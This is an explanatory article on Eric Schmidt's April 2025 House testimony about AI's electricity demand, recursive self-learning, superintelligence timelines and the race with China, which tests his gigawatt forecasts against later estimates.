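# Eric Schmidt's April 2025 House testimony on AI, electricity and superintelligence

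## The hearing and Schmidt's argument in outline

On April 9, 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, testified about artificial intelligence (AI) to a committee of the United States House of Representatives. He said that the data centers behind AI would soon need tens of gigawatts of additional power, that machines more intelligent than humans could exist within a decade, and that the United States had to build them before China did. He concluded that Congress should help get power plants and transmission lines built much faster.

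Schmidt made this case in an eight-page prepared statement, submitted to the committee before the hearing, and in spoken testimony, which included a five-minute opening and his answers to members. The thesis is the same in both, but much of the detail differs, including most of the forecasts.

### The hearing and its witnesses

The House Committee on Energy and Commerce has jurisdiction over energy, telecommunications, consumer privacy and much of health care. It issued its *Hearing Notice* (2025) a week ahead, under the title "Converting Energy into Intelligence: the Future of AI Technology, Human Discovery ...". The hearing lasted nearly four and a half hours.

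The chairman, Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, had the idea for the hearing. In *Opening Statement*, Guthrie (2025) said it came from a presentation Schmidt gave at the Library of Congress on his book "Genesis", which Guthrie thought all of Congress should hear. Schmidt wrote the book, published on November 19, 2024, with Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Craig Mundie (Princeton University, 2024), a former Microsoft executive (Connecticut Public, *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence*, 2025). Of the two co-authors, Guthrie mentioned only Kissinger, who had died in 2023.

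Guthrie said a subcommittee would normally take up such a subject, but he brought in the full committee because AI touched everything in its jurisdiction and because he wanted an energy policy and a regulatory framework that both parties could support. Investors had told him that it was hard to commit money when the rules might change every two to four years. He summed up Schmidt's message as "the U.S. versus China" and compared the importance of the outcome to that of the dollar's standing as the world's reserve currency. People in the field had told him that the country had the brainpower and the capital but needed energy and the right regulation. Guthrie therefore already accepted most of Schmidt's conclusion. The senior Democrat, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, agreed that demand for electricity would grow, but he wanted a better idea of how much and wanted to keep the cost off household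 bills.

Schmidt testified alongside three other witnesses. *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025), the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's official record of the hearing, contains the testimony of all four.

Manish Bhatia ran global operations at Micron, the only American manufacturer of memory chips. He represented a large consumer of electricity. Each chip factory Micron was planning would draw about 400 megawatts continuously, and even a momentary dip in supply could cost the company tens of millions of dollars. David Turk had been deputy secretary of energy under President Biden and had since moved to Columbia University. He urged Congress to keep the existing tax credits, grants and loans for new generation, speed up permits, and require government experts to test powerful AI models before their release. Alexandr Wang had founded Scale AI, which supplies data that AI developers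 use to train their models. He thought China had a large lead in data, and he asked for a national reserve of government data and a single federal standard for AI instead of fifty state ones.

None of the other witnesses disputed Schmidt's description of a race. Turk agreed with him that AI was "underhyped", and Wang agreed about the military dangers. But Bhatia expected the race to last longer, 15 or 20 years.

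### Schmidt's part in it

Guthrie introduced Schmidt as chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonpartisan organization that Schmidt founded in 2021 to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness in AI. Schmidt had previously chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on the technology. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, Schmidt (2025) presented the Project as a continuation of the Commission's work and repeated one of its 2021 recommendations, to create a technology council inside the White House.

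His standing with the committee came as much from Google, which he had led as chief executive and later as chairman. He was still executive chairman in 2017, when "Attention Is All You Need", a paper by Google researchers, introduced the transformer, the design underlying ChatGPT and its rivals. Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked him about the paper, and Schmidt admitted that he had not noticed it when it appeared.

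He also had a financial stake in the subject. In his opening he said he was investing in fusion, a still experimental way to generate power by the process that heats the sun, but that it would not arrive soon enough. He later told Lori Trahan, another Massachusetts Democrat, that he had invested in Commonwealth Fusion, a company in her district, and that he chaired a competitor on the West Coast. When he spoke about AI he often said "we" and "our industry", and he presented part of his opening as a list of what the industry needed.

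### Power, energy and the levels of intelligence

Most of the numbers in the testimony are in gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is a billion watts of power, the rate at which a plant produces electricity or a customer draws it. For comparison, Schmidt said that an average American nuclear plant produces about 1 GW. Energy is power added up over time, and for a whole country it is usually measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). A constant load of 1 GW consumes 8.76 TWh over the 8,760 hours of a year. One of Bhatia's factories, at 0.4 GW, would consume about 3.5 TWh a year.

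The distinction between energy and power matters because the witnesses used both. Turk cited a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that data centers used 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023, which is a share of the energy used that year. Schmidt forecast additional gigawatts, which measure power. Converting between the two requires knowing how hard the equipment runs and for how many hours.

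A data center is a building or campus full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. AI companies use data centers to train their models, by repeatedly adjusting a program against huge quantities of data, and then to run the finished models for customers. Schmidt told Troy Balderson, an Ohio Republican whose district has a large cluster of data centers, that the new ones were ten times larger than anything he had built at Google seven years earlier.

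In his prepared statement, Schmidt defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with human-level cognitive abilities. When he spoke, he said "human-level intelligence" instead of "AGI". He defined superintelligence only aloud, as intelligence higher than that of humans, and was a little imprecise about how much higher. In one answer to Guthrie, he described a partner smarter than a whole collection of people, which goes well beyond being smarter than one person.

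### The argument in steps

Put in order, Schmidt's argument has five premises and a conclusion. He never presented it as a list, and parts of it came up only under questioning.

1. AI is advancing faster than people think. Aloud, Schmidt pointed to AI programmers, which he expected to replace traditional software programmers, and to AI mathematicians, which he expected to match top graduate students within about a year. In writing he relied more on how fast the public had taken the technology up: ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, and Gmail had needed five years.

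2. It needs far more computation, and so far more electricity. He gave the technical reason to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. The familiar chatbot turns language into language, whereas the newer reasoning systems go back and forth through thousands of steps to reach a result, and they do it less efficiently than a human brain.

3. It will reach the human level and then pass it. In the opening this is a bare sequence with dates attached. In the prepared statement Schmidt described a mechanism, "recursive self-learning", in which a system trains itself on data that it has generated.

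4. Whoever arrives first gains an advantage that others cannot undo. A lead of six months may sound trivial, he told Randy Weber, a Texas Republican, but when progress is close to vertical the follower can hardly ever catch up. For this reason he was more concerned about China reaching superintelligence first than about Taiwan.

5. China is close behind. Schmidt's chief exhibit was DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models he judged to be on par with some of the best. He also credited China with state grants to its companies, capable people and a government that can simply decide.

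6. Congress must therefore get power built quickly, from every available source.

The first two premises concern electricity, and on their own they would justify building power plants at whatever pace customers' demand warranted. The other three explain the urgency. If a short lead can become permanent, then waiting several years to connect a data center to the grid may leave the country behind for good.

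In a reply to Weber, Schmidt explained why he put electricity ahead of everything else the industry needs. He said that China has very large power supplies and does not share the United States' problem. He praised Congress for the restrictions on chip exports, which were meant to slow China down, but he thought China had the advantage in power.

Guthrie asked how Schmidt reconciled his appeal for all forms of energy with climate change. Schmidt answered that climate change was real, and that the AI built with today's energy would discover new materials and cleaner energy sources. He said the country should invest in whatever it can build now because the future would be "so much cleaner and so much more efficient". Anyone who wants both more gas plants and lower emissions must also assume that AI will make those discoveries.

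### What he said and what he wrote

The House Committee on Energy and Commerce printed the two texts almost back to back, the opening from page 11 of the record and the prepared statement from page 13, and it is easy to run them together. Jennifer McClellan, a Virginia Democrat, did so during the hearing. She credited Schmidt's opening statement with a remark about AI outpacing the ability of society and government to adapt, a sentence that he had written and never spoke. (After the hearing he also sent written answers to members' questions, a third text that is separate from both.)

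| Subject | Spoken testimony | Prepared statement |
|---|---|---|
| A single large data center | 10 GW | 1 to 5 GW, possibly up to 10 GW |
| Added demand from all data centers | 29 GW by 2027 and 67 GW more by 2030 | No forecast |
| Energy for future computation | No multiple given | "potentially 100x more energy" |
| Human-level AI | Within 3 to 4 years, in some people's view | No date |
| Superintelligence | Possible within a decade | No date |
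| Recursive self-learning | Absent | Described, with mathematics and programming as the likeliest fields |
| A six-month lead | Almost impossible to close | Absent |
| China's position | "very close behind us" | The American lead is fragile and the gap is closing |
| Dialogue with China | Absent | Necessary, on shared dangers |
| Natural gas | Central to the near-term supply, with renewables | Absent |

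Schmidt wrote in his testimony that the exact arrival of AGI was difficult to predict and that policymakers should prepare anyway. At the hearing he gave estimates, though not as his alone. He said that "some people" expected human-level AI in 3 to 4 years, and "we believe, as an industry" that superintelligence could follow within the decade. Later, in reply to Cliff Bentz, an Oregon Republican who wanted a case that the public could grasp, he said, without attribution, that in 5 to 10 years every American would have the equivalent of an Einstein on their phone.

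The written passage on recursive self-learning also links Schmidt's argument about electricity more closely to his argument about superintelligence. He wrote that a system that trains on its own data would rely "only on electricity to advance". If so, the supply of power directly determines how fast AI moves beyond the human level. Members who only listened heard a looser connection, that better AI needs more computing, which needs more power.

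Schmidt's written and spoken testimony also differed on energy sources. In the prepared statement, he named advanced nuclear power, fusion and long-duration storage as parts of a diverse supply. At the hearing, where several members pressed him about gas, coal and renewables, he said the country would probably have to pursue natural gas plants combined with renewables.

In both his prepared statement and his spoken testimony, Schmidt described a race with China that the United States has to win. In the prepared statement, he added that "dialogue remains crucial" and named two dangers that the countries share: terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and a conflict that escalates by accident. He wanted channels between the governments to deal with both dangers while they competed. He did not mention such channels in his opening remarks or his answers.

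## The forecast of electricity demand

Schmidt told the committee that data centers would need an additional 29 GW of power by 2027 and "67 more gigawatts by 2030", a total of 96 GW of new demand in less than six years. He said companies were planning individual data centers of 10 GW, and ten of those would use up the whole amount.

When Ocasio-Cortez asked him to repeat the figures, he rounded them. He said the United States would need about 90 GW in the next three to five years, and compared this with the country's roughly 90 nuclear plants of 1 GW each. He was counting reactors, and many plants have more than one. He called it "insane, in terms of a build". Ninety is close to the sum of the 29 and 67 in his opening, so he apparently meant the second figure to be added to the first, and he was talking about the United States alone. He never said whether he meant data centers' average electricity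 use or the capacity the grid must have ready for them, which can differ by a factor of two.

### Where the figures came from

Schmidt said the forecast was the one he thought most likely among several estimates, but he did not name its author. His prepared statement contains no forecast, and a search for the two figures does not lead to a published forecast.

Two estimates from the time are close in size to Schmidt's numbers, but nothing else connects them to his. *Load Growth Is Here to Stay, but Are Data Centers?* (2024), a white paper from the energy consultancy E3, cites a Boston Consulting Group forecast of 60 to 90 GW of new data center demand between 2023 and 2030. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, expected American AI data centers to grow by 80 GW, from 4 GW in 2024 to 84 GW by 2030. The committee put that 2025 CSIS report into the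 hearing record.

The 10 GW figure for a data center is also hard to confirm. Schmidt told Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, that data centers needed 5 GW, and Scott Peters, a California Democrat, remarked that he had previously heard 5 and was now hearing 10. John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, described a gas plant planned for Homer City in his state that would produce up to 4.5 GW and rank among the largest generating sites in the country. A 10 GW data center would need more than two such plants. Analysts could name only smaller projects. In August 2025 S&P Global reported on a study by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American power industry's research body, which listed a 1.2 GW campus in Abilene, Texas, for 2026. The study also mentioned a 5 GW project for 2030 whose sponsors might already have canceled it.

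### Why reasoning models need more power

Schmidt attributed the growth to the move from chatbots to reasoning systems. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the computer runs the model once for each token, so electricity use rises with the number of tokens. An early chatbot started on its answer immediately, so a reply of a few hundred words took a few hundred runs or a little more. A reasoning model first writes out its working, trying an approach, checking it, and going back to try another, and may produce many thousands of tokens before a short answer.

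Schmidt called this "reinforcement learning", though strictly that term refers to a method for training such models. The model attempts a problem many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Because every attempt is a long piece of reasoning, both training and using the model take more computation.

It is uncertain how much more energy AI will need. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, paraphrased the head of the chipmaker Nvidia as saying that the amount of computation had easily grown a hundredfold. Schmidt had written of "potentially 100x more energy", without giving a date or starting point. A hundred times the computation does not require a hundred times the energy, because chips improve. Bhatia told Tonko that each new generation of memory chips, every 18 to 24 months, does the same work with less power, and that Micron's memory for AI systems used 30 percent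 less than its competitors'. A hundred times the 4 GW that CSIS attributed to AI data centers in 2024 would be 400 GW, about four times what Schmidt forecast aloud for 2030. His written and spoken figures are therefore different claims, unless one assumes that efficiency will absorb most of the increase.

AI also still accounts for only 15 to 25 percent of data centers' power use, according to Energy Central's summary of EPRI's 2026 estimates. Most of the rest goes to ordinary computing, such as video streaming. Schmidt's explanation therefore applies to a minority of the load, which would have to grow very fast to add 90 GW.

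### "From 3 percent to 99 percent"

Just before he gave the 29 and 67 GW figures, Schmidt said that many people think the industry's share of demand will "go from 3 percent to 99 percent of total generation", which cannot be right. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce printed the sentence uncorrected in its official record, and no member asked him about it. In *Transcript*, a separate and lightly edited version from the website Tech Policy Press, Iyer (2025) gives the same two numbers and asks readers to refer to the audio when quoting. The agreement between the two versions makes a typing error less likely, but only the recording can confirm what he said.

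Schmidt's own forecast of 96 GW of new data center demand by 2030 is far too low to support the 99 percent figure. A constant load of 96 GW uses about 841 TWh a year. Orrerie's *The Power Bill*, an unofficial compilation of federal statistics, gives a national total of 4,097 TWh for 2024 and a forecast of about 4,283 TWh for 2026. The new data centers would use about a fifth of either total. Adding the 176 TWh that data centers already used in 2023, and raising the 2024 national total by the same 841 TWh, brings the share to 21 percent. This is a high estimate, because it assumes that every new data center runs at full power all year. To use 99 percent of the 2024 total, data centers would have to draw a constant 463 GW, nearly five times Schmidt's forecast for 2030.

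Several outlets repeated the incorrect 99 percent figure. Futurism's *Power Hungry* quoted it without comment. TechBriefly's *AI could consume 99% electricity, ex-Google CEO warns* (2025) changed it from a share of American generation to a share of the world's electricity, as did a Portuguese headline, Dataconomy's *Eric Schmidt diz que a IA pode comer 99% da energia mundial* (2025). All three also reported the 29 and 67 GW figures, from which readers could have worked out that the percentage was wrong. Buntz's trade-press article *Ex-Google CEO details massive AI energy needs at House hearing* (2025) was more careful, quoting the 10 GW data centers and Turk's percentages but omitting the 99 percent.

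Schmidt may have meant 9 percent, though he has not confirmed this in the hearing record. The figure was a familiar one. Later in the hearing, Rick Allen, a Georgia Republican, put it to him as the share of American electricity that data centers could consume by about 2030. The Well News' *Study Finds Data Center Electricity Use Could Double by 2030* had reported it from EPRI in 2024. A month before the hearing, the Atlantic Council's *To win the AI race* (2025) gave the same forecast as one in eleven electrons, up from about 4 percent in 2023. Schmidt was also stumbling in that sentence, and a repeated "nine" would be transcribed as 99.

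But 9 percent does not fit well with his gigawatt figures either. It would amount to roughly 400 TWh in 2030, and data centers were already using 176 TWh, so the additional 96 GW would have to run at only a quarter to a third of its capacity. If he meant 9 percent, he probably took it from a much more cautious forecast than the one he quoted next.

### Other forecasts at the time

Two other witnesses, Turk and Bhatia, also gave figures. In *One Page Summary of David M. Turk Testimony* and the attached full statement, Turk relied on an estimate from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which he considered the most rigorous. Bhatia said that American demand could rise by 128 GW, or more than 15 percent, in five years. Turk also cited the 128 GW figure and attributed it to the consultancy Grid Strategies, which had raised its five-year forecast to that level from 23 GW within two years. The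 forecast covers all new demand, including factories, electric vehicles and the heating of buildings. If Schmidt's figure of 96 GW was right, data centers alone would account for three quarters of the increase.

| Forecast | What it counts | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, spoken testimony | US data centers | 29 GW more by 2027, 96 GW more by 2030 |
| Berkeley Lab, in Turk | US data centers | From 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023 to between 6.7 and 12 percent in 2028 |
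| EPRI, highest case, in Atlantic Council | US data centers | From about 4 percent in 2023 to 9 percent in 2030 |
| CSIS | US data centers for AI only | From 4 GW in 2024 to 84 GW in 2030 |
| Grid Strategies, in Turk | All US demand | 128 GW more in five years |

The global forecasts that CSIS collected differed even more. The research organization RAND expected AI data centers alone to need 327 GW by 2030, while the consultancy McKinsey expected data centers of every kind to need 171 to 219 GW.

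Some of the disagreement is only about units. A data center's rated capacity is the most power it can draw. Its average load is lower because not all its machines work at full speed all the time. E3 assumed that data centers draw 86 percent of capacity on average. Berkeley Lab's forecast for 2028, which Orrerie gives as 325 to 580 TWh and CSIS as 74 to 132 GW, implies about 50 percent. Schmidt's 96 GW would consume 723 TWh a year at E3's rate and about 420 TWh at Berkeley Lab's.

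Average load and capacity are easy to confuse. CSIS showed Berkeley Lab's figures rising from 20 GW in 2023 to between 74 and 132 GW in 2028, roughly a four- to sevenfold increase. But the 2023 figure is average load (176 TWh divided by 8.76), while the 2028 figures are capacity. Measured in energy, demand rises to between 1.8 and 3.3 times its 2023 level in the same forecast. If Schmidt meant capacity, his forecast of 96 GW of growth by 2030 is slightly above the top of Berkeley Lab's range, which implies up to 92 GW of growth between 2023 and 2028. If he meant average load, it is about twice the top of that range.

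Duplicate requests are another reason. A developer planning one data center may apply for a connection in several places and take whichever comes first, and each utility may count the project in its forecast. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, told the hearing that the Texas grid operator expected peak demand to rise from 80 or 85 GW to 150 GW within four to five years. That increase in one state is half of what Grid Strategies forecast for the whole country. Signed contracts are a more reliable guide to demand, and Balderson said that those in central Ohio came to 5 GW by 2030.

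Chip supply also limits electricity demand. A finished building without processors uses hardly any electricity, so a forecast based on connection requests can be much higher than one based on the equipment that manufacturers can deliver. Nobody knows how far efficiency will offset the growth. Ocasio-Cortez noted that gas prices fell 8 percent after DeepSeek announced a model that consumed 50 to 75 percent less energy. Investors evidently expected less demand. But cheaper computation can also lead people to use more of it, which reduces or eliminates the saving. E3 also considered it possible that data centers were near the top of a "hype" cycle and that demand would fall short of expectations.

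### Demand since the hearing

Analysts disagree about how much electricity American data centers use. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* estimates that they used 366 TWh in 2025, an average of 42 GW. *Data center energy demand forecasted to soar nearly 300% through 2035* (De Chant 2025) reports a similar figure of 40 GW from the research firm BloombergNEF. EPRI's 2026 estimate, reported in E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*, is lower, at roughly 4.5 percent of American electricity. With a national total of 4,283 TWh, that is about 193 TWh, or 22 GW. The high and low estimates differ by about 20 GW, two thirds of the increase that Schmidt forecast for 2027.

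The worldwide total suggests that the lower estimate is closer to the truth. *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Enlit World, April 2026) reported that the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, estimated that the world's data centers used about 485 TWh in 2025. The US share of that would be two fifths by EPRI's figure and three quarters by S&P Global's. Three quarters seems too high because China and Europe also have large data center industries.

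The pace of growth in demand is a better test of Schmidt's forecast than the level of demand. To add 29 GW between April 2025 and the end of 2027, data centers' demand would have to grow by a little under 11 GW a year. S&P Global expects data centers to use 728 TWh in 2030, which implies that their average load will grow by about 8 GW a year. BloombergNEF expects 106 GW by 2035, which implies growth of 6 to 7 GW a year. At those rates, data centers would draw 18 to 23 GW more at the end of 2027 than at the time of the hearing.

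If Schmidt meant electricity drawn, demand is not on course to meet his forecast of 29 GW by 2027, and the likely result is 18 to 23 GW, or about 60 to 80 percent of it. If he meant capacity, the answer depends on how much of their capacity the new data centers use. At E3's figure of 86 percent, that load requires 21 to 26 GW of capacity, somewhat less than he forecast. At Berkeley Lab's 50 percent, it requires more than 36 GW, and his forecast would be too low. The utilities' figures may also miss some of the growth. S&P Global reported that operators were turning to on-site generators because the grid could not supply them quickly enough. One utility had contracted for 100 MW of fuel cells to serve data centers, with an option to expand to 1 GW.

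Schmidt's forecast for 2030 requires another 22 GW every year after 2027, double the earlier pace. S&P Global's forecast implies 41 GW of additional average load between 2025 and 2030, less than half of his 96 GW. EPRI now expects data centers to use 9 to 17 percent of American electricity by 2030, and even 17 percent is well below his figure if he meant average load. The closest match is Grid Strategies' newer forecast, which Orrerie reports as 166 GW of growth in peak demand by about 2030, with some 90 GW linked to data centers. But that forecast is for demand at the grid's busiest hour, and duplicate requests can inflate it.

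Schmidt's forecast seemed extravagant in April 2025, but it was closer to the consensus by the end of that year, as American forecasts kept rising. EPRI's range for 2030 is 60 percent higher than the one it published in 2024. Marshall (2025), in *Data center boom may need 36% more power than previously thought*, reported that BloombergNEF had raised its forecast for the next decade by 36 percent within months, after companies announced about 140 more projects.

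The IEA has changed its forecast much less. The day after the hearing, it forecast that data centers worldwide would use 945 TWh in 2030 (S&P Global, 2025). *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, November 2026) gives the agency's latest projection as 1,000 TWh, assuming governments carry out their stated policies. That is 515 TWh more than the 485 TWh used worldwide in 2025. Schmidt's 96 GW, for the United States alone, would use 841 TWh a year if it ran constantly. At half load, it would use about four fifths of the projected worldwide increase. The agency expects delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment to hold back construction. It found that planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia already far exceed what the local grids can support, and that developers will not build all of them.

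## Superintelligence and the race with China

Schmidt's case for building power plants quickly depends on three claims: that AI will learn to improve itself, that it will surpass the human level within about a decade, and that nobody will be able to catch up with whoever reaches that point first.

### Self-improvement

In his prepared statement, Schmidt called the mechanism "recursive self-learning". In mathematics, it works roughly as follows. Someone states a theorem in a formal language that a computer can read, and the model writes many attempts at a proof. A separate program, the proof checker, accepts an attempt only if every step follows from earlier ones. The developer trains the model on the accepted proofs, which makes it more likely to reason that way again, then repeats the process with harder theorems.

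If a model finds a correct proof once in a hundred tries, ten thousand tries yield about a hundred correct proofs that no human wrote. After training on them, the model might succeed once in twenty tries. A model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from, so the problems have to get harder gradually.

Programming allows a similar loop, because a computer can run a program and test the result. Schmidt singled out the two fields because they are "largely self-contained", whereas biology needs experiments in the real world. But tests are a weaker check than a proof checker, because a faulty program can pass them and a good one can fail. Epoch AI, a research group, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) that OpenAI gave up on that programming benchmark partly because many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

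Schmidt's claim that such systems would rely only on electricity is also too strong. They need chips, a reliable way to check their answers and a supply of worthwhile problems, and he expected them to draw on the internet and other models.

A model that learns from its own proofs gets better at proofs. Recursive self-improvement is the larger claim that AI will do the research that produces better AI. Programming links the two, since much AI research consists of writing code and running experiments.

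Schmidt told the committee that the industry would build AI mathematicians as good as top graduate students "in the next year", so by April 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong post by djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Most of this progress came shortly after Schmidt's deadline, but it goes far beyond what he predicted, so if anything he was too cautious.

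Schmidt gave no date for his other example, AI programmers who "will replace traditional software programmers". AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but this has changed programmers' jobs more than it has eliminated them. *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), from the coding company Cognition, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. The best score in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) was 49.1 percent. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Schmidt said the very best programmers would become more valuable, because humans still need to control these systems.

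The mathematical results are what one would expect if self-learning works, but they do not show a system advancing by itself. Anthropic reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) that dozens of AI agents had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. A human researcher directed the agents, and people had already proved the theorem.

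Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, object that success of this kind is a poor guide to self-improvement. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. Most attempts to measure progress toward self-improvement use checkable tasks. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

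The disagreement is largely about what AI research consists of. Some of it is easy to check, such as whether new code runs faster or a new model scores higher. Other parts, such as choosing a worthwhile question or recognizing that a good score is meaningless, can't be checked automatically. The rejected papers suggest that this work still needs people, though they come from a first round of trials that the researchers plan to repeat with better models. A laboratory can speed up its research a great deal by automating only the checkable part, but it would still need people, whereas Schmidt's system would need only electricity.

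### The dates

Schmidt said "some people" expected human-level AI to arrive between April 2028 and April 2029. He endorsed only the later forecast, including himself in the industry that believed superintelligence could follow by 2035. He told Guthrie less precisely that superintelligence would happen "in our lifetimes".

Three months later, at a conference in Paris, Schmidt called the first group the "San Francisco Consensus". *Eric Schmidt's San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence* (Sadki, 2025) reports that he described a shared belief among Silicon Valley's leaders that AI would fundamentally transform life within three to six years. These leaders know more than outsiders about what is coming because they see models before release, but they are also using this forecast to raise money.

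Outside experts give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting events, said 2047. This milestone is harder than matching an average person but easier than superintelligence, which Schmidt's industry expected at least 12 years sooner.

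The outsiders' recent record is worse, however. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He found that superforecasters were furthest off, AI experts had predicted slower progress than occurred, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. That is a reason to take Schmidt's dates seriously, but Todd scored only near-term forecasts, such as those of revenue and benchmark results, and being right about those does not make someone right about 2035.

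There may be no single date to forecast. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the idea of a rapid leap from human-level AI to superintelligence to 1990s science fiction, and call it a scandal that the idea still shapes debate. That origin does not make the idea false, but the same generation of AI has solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades and written research papers that reviewers rejected. It passed the human level in some kinds of work while remaining below it in others, so whether Schmidt's 2028 date proves right could depend on which work one counts.

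### The six-month lead

Schmidt's warning to Weber about a six-month lead applies when the slope of innovation is "near vertical", according to the text the House Committee on Energy and Commerce printed.

But a steep slope alone does not stop a follower from catching up. Suppose that AI's capability doubles every six months and that the follower repeats the leader's progress six months later. The leader is then always twice as capable. If capability doubled every month, the leader would always be 64 times as capable. In both cases, the follower reaches each level six months after the leader.

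The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's grows only if progress is faster than exponential, as it might be if each improvement in AI shortened the wait for the next. In the simplest example, capability is proportional to 1 divided by the time left until some future date, when it would become infinite. A leader with *t* months left has capability 1/*t*, and a follower six months behind has 1/(*t* + 6). The leader is therefore (*t* + 6)/*t* times as capable, a ratio that rises as *t* shrinks.

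| Months left for the leader | Leader's advantage if capability doubles every six months | Leader's advantage if growth runs to a finite date |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 2 times | 3 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 7 times |

Schmidt's argument therefore depends on a strong form of self-improvement. Even then the lead would be temporary, because no real system can improve without limit. Once a shortage of chips, power or new ideas slowed the leader down, the follower would start to catch up. To make the lead permanent, the leader would have to use its few months ahead to stop the follower.

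Schmidt described what China might do with such a lead. He told Gary Palmer, an Alabama Republican, that within five years China could mount cyberattacks on American infrastructure that the United States could not defend against. He told Guthrie that any war over Taiwan would be fought by swarms of intelligent drones. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI capability will bring power so quickly. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published six days after the hearing, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They have since argued that human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects. Cyberattacks are the hardest case for their argument, because attackers can use AI without waiting for the rest of society to adopt it.

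### Copying, chips and China's position

The argument also assumes that the follower has to repeat the leader's work. Schmidt gave the committee a reason to doubt this when Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, asked whether Chinese companies had trained their models by misusing American ones. Schmidt described distillation, in which a developer asks someone else's model questions and trains its own on the answers. He said there was "lots of evidence" that Chinese developers had done this and that the industry had found no way to prevent it.

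Distillation takes little compute because the leader has already done the search. The leader's model may need thousands of attempts to find a good solution, but a follower can train on the one that worked. If followers can do this, a lead is hard to keep, and the faster the leader advances, the more there is to copy. Schmidt's remedy was "more offense, not more defense", meaning more investment to stay ahead. That makes sense if the country needs to keep renewing a short lead, but it fits poorly with the idea that a six-month lead could decide the race permanently.

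His account of DeepSeek was not entirely consistent. He wrote in his prepared statement that its V3 model showed China "moving beyond imitation to become a true innovator", but his answer to Bilirakis suggested imitation, though the company may have done both. Wang told Mariannette Miller-Meeks, an Iowa Republican, that the United States was still ahead in computing power but probably only level with China in algorithms, because Chinese developers had copied American inventions quickly.

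A company can prevent rivals from copying a model by denying them the access they need to question it. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones. If they keep those models for internal use, followers could not catch up by copying them, and Schmidt's argument would be stronger than it was in 2025.

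By the end of 2026 China was still close behind. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model and the best that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The gap is wider in some fields. In October, Epoch AI put open models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Neither figure includes unreleased American models, so the real gap is probably larger.

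A short lag is consistent with Schmidt's theory, because the lag in months is the same on both curves above. But it does show that China can keep up with much less computing. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more electricity for the same work.

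This counts against Schmidt's claim that energy is the key constraint. He told Weber, correctly, that China does not have America's power problem, and in July 2025 he was still calling electricity AI's "natural limit" (Smith, 2025, *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail*). If power decided the race, China should have the larger data centers. Limited access to chips appears to be holding it back, which suggests that the export restrictions he praised have mattered more than he acknowledged. Electricity may still be the main constraint on the United States, which has the chips but needs power to run them. That is a reason to build power plants, but it is weaker evidence that China will win if the United States builds them slowly.

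### "Superintelligence Strategy"

In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). Schmidt had warned against acting on that belief a month before the hearing. The warning appeared in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), which he wrote with Wang, his fellow witness, and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety.

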